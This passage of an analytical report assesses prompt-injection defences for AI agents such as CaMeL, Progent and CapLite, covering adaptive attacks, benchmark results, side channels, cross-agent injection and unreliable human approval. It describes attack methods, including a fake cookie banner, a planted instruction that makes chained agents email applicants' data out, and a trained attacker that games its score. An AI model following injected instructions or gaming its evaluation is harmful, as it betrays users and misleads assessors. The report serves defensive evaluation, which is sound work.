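Five extra tokens nearly tripled the success rate of each attack, and a real attacker can easily write a longer email. Pandya and colleagues therefore want results at several token budgets. Against a strong defence, the success rate would rise only slightly even if the budget grew a lot. The same reasoning applies to attempts, hours and money.

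**Freedom to adapt.** In three of Jain and colleagues' scenarios, an attacker that could see its previous attempts won 13 of 36 contests. With the same fifteen attempts per contest but no access to that history, it won none. Jain and colleagues also saved successful attacks and replayed them. These worked 67% of the time on the model they had originally beaten, but only 12% of the time on the other two models. That 12% is much lower than the transfer rates Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found, so a supplier can't assume that attacks collected elsewhere will expose its own model's weaknesses. A low success rate from replaying such attacks mostly shows that they were written for other models.

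Comparing fixed and adaptive attacks on different cases can overstate how much adapting helps attackers. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that the highest success rate, averaged over several defences on a small model, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. But the fixed attacks covered 420 cases and the adaptive ones a subset of 40 that the researchers describe as vulnerable, so part of the rise may come from the choice of cases.

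A test is more credible if someone independent of the supplier runs it. Outsiders have repeatedly found attacks that a defence's designers missed, even though the designers know it best. Whoever runs the test also makes many small decisions that affect the result. In Gray Swan's competition, participants could try an attack privately before submitting it for judging. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions, and a supplier could truthfully quote either figure. It could also choose an attack goal that its model happens to resist, such as making the model print an unrelated word.

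Someone other than the supplier should therefore set the attacker's goals, decide what counts as a success and keep the transcripts. The transcripts are needed because automated attackers can game the scoring too. Nasr and colleagues' trained attacker learned to raise its score against StruQ by repeating a phrase so often that the model echoed it, which revealed nothing about the defence. An assessor who read only the scores would have wrongly recorded a successful attack.

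## What do provable agent designs cost, and what do they leave open?

A certificate for a design such as CaMeL can cover every wording of an email, but a buyer also needs to know how much work the agent can still complete and which attacks the guarantee doesn't cover.

### What CaMeL costs

AgentDojo is a set of 97 simulated office, messaging, banking and travel tasks in which an attacker plants instructions in the emails, files and web pages the agent reads. It measures how often the agent completes the user's task and how often it carries out the attacker's.

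Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL, using OpenAI's o3 model, completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. It used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. Many companies would consider that a modest tradeoff for protection that doesn't depend on the attacker's wording.

Weaker models lose much more performance with CaMeL, because its planner has to write a working program before it sees any data. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models, most of them small, on AgentDojo. With no attacker present, the models completed 59.4% of tasks unprotected and 24.9% with CaMeL. In 68% of its attempts, one model failed to produce a program that ran. CaMeL used about six times as many tokens as the unprotected agent per task completed under attack.

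CaMeL reduces task completion less for stronger models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on industrial maintenance tasks that a coordinating agent divides among four others. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures happened because the agents had committed to a plan before seeing any data. Sometimes a tool's result showed that the task needed another step, which the plan didn't include.

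Fixed attacks can no longer show how much security a design such as CaMeL adds to the strongest models. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without any protection, so from these figures alone CaMeL would appear only to reduce the work completed. A fair comparison needs attackers who adapt, because human attackers broke all 13 models in Gray Swan's competition.

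### Tasks that change along the way

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan because of something it reads. All 60 tasks in *AgentDyn* require this. For example, a checkout page might tell the shopper to log in first, and an agent that ignores every outside instruction can't finish the purchase.

The table compares CaMeL with two other designs. Progent checks each tool call against a policy that a language model writes from the user's request. In DRIFT, a model plans the task and lists the permitted values, and a validator can then approve departures from the plan. The AgentDojo figures are Xu and colleagues' averages for 15 open-weight models, and the AgentDyn figures are for GPT-4o. All the attacks were fixed in advance.

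| Design | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attacks succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 59.4% | 16.7% | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Progent | 43.8% | 4.9% | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 1.5% | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL completed no AgentDyn tasks with any model. *ActGuard* (2026), which presents a rival defence, reports that CaMeL also completed none under attack with a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

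The test conditions may explain part of CaMeL's score of zero. Li and colleagues told every agent to finish without asking the user for confirmation, which rules out one way of resolving a blocked call. *AutoDojo* (2026), another set of attack tests, leaves CaMeL out of its AgentDyn results because somebody would have to write extensive policies for each group of tasks. CaMeL failed even the 18 of the 60 tasks that *AutoDojo* classes as fully specified by the user's request.

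Planning is even harder for an agent that operates an ordinary computer, because the screen's contents can't be known in advance. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write long programs with a fallback for each likely surprise, such as a cookie banner covering the page. These plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about 5 on AgentDojo. The protected agent solved 28% of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without protection, or 57% if success in any of five attempts counted. Repeated attempts may be acceptable for a task such as changing a font, but not for making a payment.

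Foerster and colleagues also found an attack that stays within the plan. They hid a fake cookie banner in an advertisement, and the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's website. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) therefore distinguishes control-flow integrity, which means that every action belongs to the approved plan, from data-flow integrity, which means that the outcome also stays within what the user authorised. If the email assistant's plan is to pay whenever an email reports an approval, a forged approval violates only data-flow integrity. A certificate has to state which of the two it covers.

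### The Progent reproduction

In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues attacked Progent using knowledge of how it works. They used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, as both the agent and the policy writer. They took eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo groups, paired each task with every attack goal in its group, and ran the test three times. Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%.

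Their adaptive attack described the malicious action as a necessary, already authorised step, in the hope that the policy writer would permit it. It succeeded only 2.6% of the time, less often than the standard attack. They suggest that the softer wording also made the agent less likely to obey, so the weakness of the attack may explain the low figure as much as the strength of the defence does.

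The result is weak evidence. All the attacks used one handwritten template, with no automated search for better ones. In one of the three groups, no attack succeeded even without Progent, so only the other two groups can show whether it helped. Testing with a small model may also make the defence look stronger than it is. In Xu and colleagues' tests, fixed attacks got past Progent 3.0% of the time with the smallest Qwen3 model and 14.2% with the largest.

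The protection also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many model calls. *INFUSE* (2026) reports no clear drop in attack success from its own adaptations of Progent and CaMeL, and limits that finding to those adaptations. An assessor therefore has to examine the version on sale rather than rely on the design's name.

### Wrong labels and pasted text

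The labels in CaMeL and FIDES can be wrong. Suppose a developer connects the assistant to a shared mailbox and forgets to label it. FIDES's deployed form treats unlabeled content as trusted, as Narisetty and colleagues note, so a stranger's email could trigger a refund. A certificate can state the labels as an assumption by listing every data source and how the system treats it. The assessor can check the list and require the system to treat anything missing from it as untrusted.

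Labels can also disappear when one agent instructs another. Suppose the email assistant summarises a refund request and sends the summary to a separate payments agent. The payments agent treats the summary as its user's request, so it also trusts any order carried over from the original email. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three CaMeL agents. An instruction planted in a database of job applicants passed harmlessly through two of them and made the third email the applicants' details to an outsider. They had set no policies, and one restricting who may receive such details might have stopped the email. Passing outside content through a separate, labelled channel blocked every attack of this kind in their tests. A certificate for a single agent should therefore list the other agents which that agent may instruct.

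A user can also enter hostile text herself. A caller posing as IT support might persuade Alice to paste a "fix" into the assistant, which treats whatever she enters as trusted. A certificate can state the assumption that the user's requests are her own, but no assessor can verify it, and a single phone call can make it false. The supplier could have the interface label pasted text as untrusted, but Alice would then have to confirm more of her legitimate requests.

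### Side channels and misleading summaries

CaMeL's designers demonstrated two side channels in their own system. In one, the agent's actions depend indirectly on a secret, and in the other, an attacker triggers an error that reveals something about the secret. For example, the assistant might compare a figure in the attacker's email with the user's bank balance and stop with an error if the balance is lower. An attacker who expects a reply and gets none then learns something about the balance, although no message contained it. A certificate can list the channels that its proof covers, such as the content and order of messages, but its issuer can't safely assume that no others exist.

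A misleading summary can cause harm without a hidden channel or a forbidden tool call. For example, the assistant may repeat an email's false claim that a supplier has changed its bank account, and Alice may then update the payment records herself. CaMeL's designers explicitly exclude such harm from their goals. Xu and colleagues left 20 of AgentDojo's 949 cases out of their attack success rates because the attacker in those cases wanted only a sentence in the agent's answer. A certificate has to state this gap as an exclusion and cannot simply assume that every summary is accurate, because the attack works by making a summary inaccurate.

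### Policies written by a model

If Alice asks the assistant to handle her refund requests, a model might write a policy that allows refunds of any amount to anyone. The program that enforces the policy could then pay a thief even while working correctly. Xu and colleagues found that Progent's model-written policies let through 676 of 13,935 attack attempts, with failures on 14 of the 15 models. CaMeL, using policies written by its designers, let through 20. An assessor can certify a design on the assumption that its policy is correct if somebody reviewed the policy beforehand and nobody can change it unnoticed. The assessor can't do this when a model writes a new policy for each request, because there is no fixed policy to review.

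Xu and colleagues' own design, CapLite, gets its policy from fixed rules. A program uses each tool's documentation to work out which arguments decide whom or what an action affects. CapLite allows a payment only if the recipient and amount appear in the user's request or the user confirms them. The model must commit to all its payments and messages before it reads anything. None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded, as the rules imply. When Xu and colleagues let the planner add actions after reading, 53 of 7,432 attacks succeeded.

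With no attacker present, CapLite completed 28.1% of tasks, slightly more than CaMeL but less than half as many as the unprotected agent. It also has to ask for confirmation whenever the user describes a recipient without naming them, as in "refund whoever sent the latest email".

### People who approve everything

Many of these designs ask the user to decide when their rules don't settle a case, so part of the protection depends on how carefully the user answers. Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Most of these prompts probably concern safe commands, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless.

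A test by Anthropic is better evidence. The blog Hyrax reports that human reviewers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic used the test to justify letting a model do the reviewing, so it had an interest in the result. But other evidence also suggests that human review is unreliable. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval.

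Better prompts can help. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers judged an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe. Some requests looked harmless on their own. For example, the agent asked to send a report to an approved auditor, but the report contained data that the user had said must not leave the company.

| What the volunteers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Honest requests approved | Median time |
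|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The action, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The difference between the last two displays could be due to chance. Each volunteer made only 12 decisions, so fatigue had little time to develop. Even at a 24.2% approval rate, an attacker who could trigger ten independent requests would have a 94% chance of getting at least one approved.

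A certificate's claims therefore shouldn't depend on people reading what they approve. The assessor can instead plant unsafe requests among ordinary ones during normal work and state what share of the unsafe ones people approved.

### How many tasks have a fixed plan?

Foerster and colleagues argue that computer tasks are more predictable than they look, and that planners will anticipate more as models improve. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* adds that the usual comparisons are unfair to provable designs because they let the unprotected agent act freely, whereas a careful company would make it ask before every consequential action. When the paper's Microsoft-led team counted only tasks that needed no approval, an ordinary agent using o3-mini completed 24.3% of AgentDojo and FIDES completed 50.1%. A version of FIDES that took its policies into account when planning completed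 59.1%.

That version can also ask the user to endorse a whole email. If a trusted colleague sends Alice a list of ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But if an attacker has added an eleventh job and Alice overlooks it, the agent carries out that job too.

On the other side, Li and colleagues argue that useful agents have to act on what they read, as with the morning's refund requests. Narisetty and colleagues think the deepest open problem in the field is working out which of these tasks can be secured. Better planning can't help when an honest email and a forged one give the agent identical evidence.

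Both sides largely agree on what the designs can do, but disagree about how often real work requires more. Benchmarks can't settle this because their designers chose the mix of tasks. Suppose an agent design completes 80% of the tasks that can follow a fixed plan and none of those that need the plan to change. It would complete 72% of all tasks at a company where 10% need a changing plan, but only 32% at a company where 60% do.

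Four measurements would help decide the matter:

- the share of a company's real requests, weighted by their value, for which somebody could write down every step and fallback before reading any outside content
- the share of tasks that protected and unprotected agents complete with the same maximum number of approvals
- the share of planted unsafe requests that people approve when they see as many prompts a day as each design produces
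- the success rate of attackers who know the design and can adapt, including harm done through permitted actions

A company can take the first measurement from its own records before it buys anything. It could pick a few hundred past requests at random and have two people independently try to write the plan for each without opening the emails.
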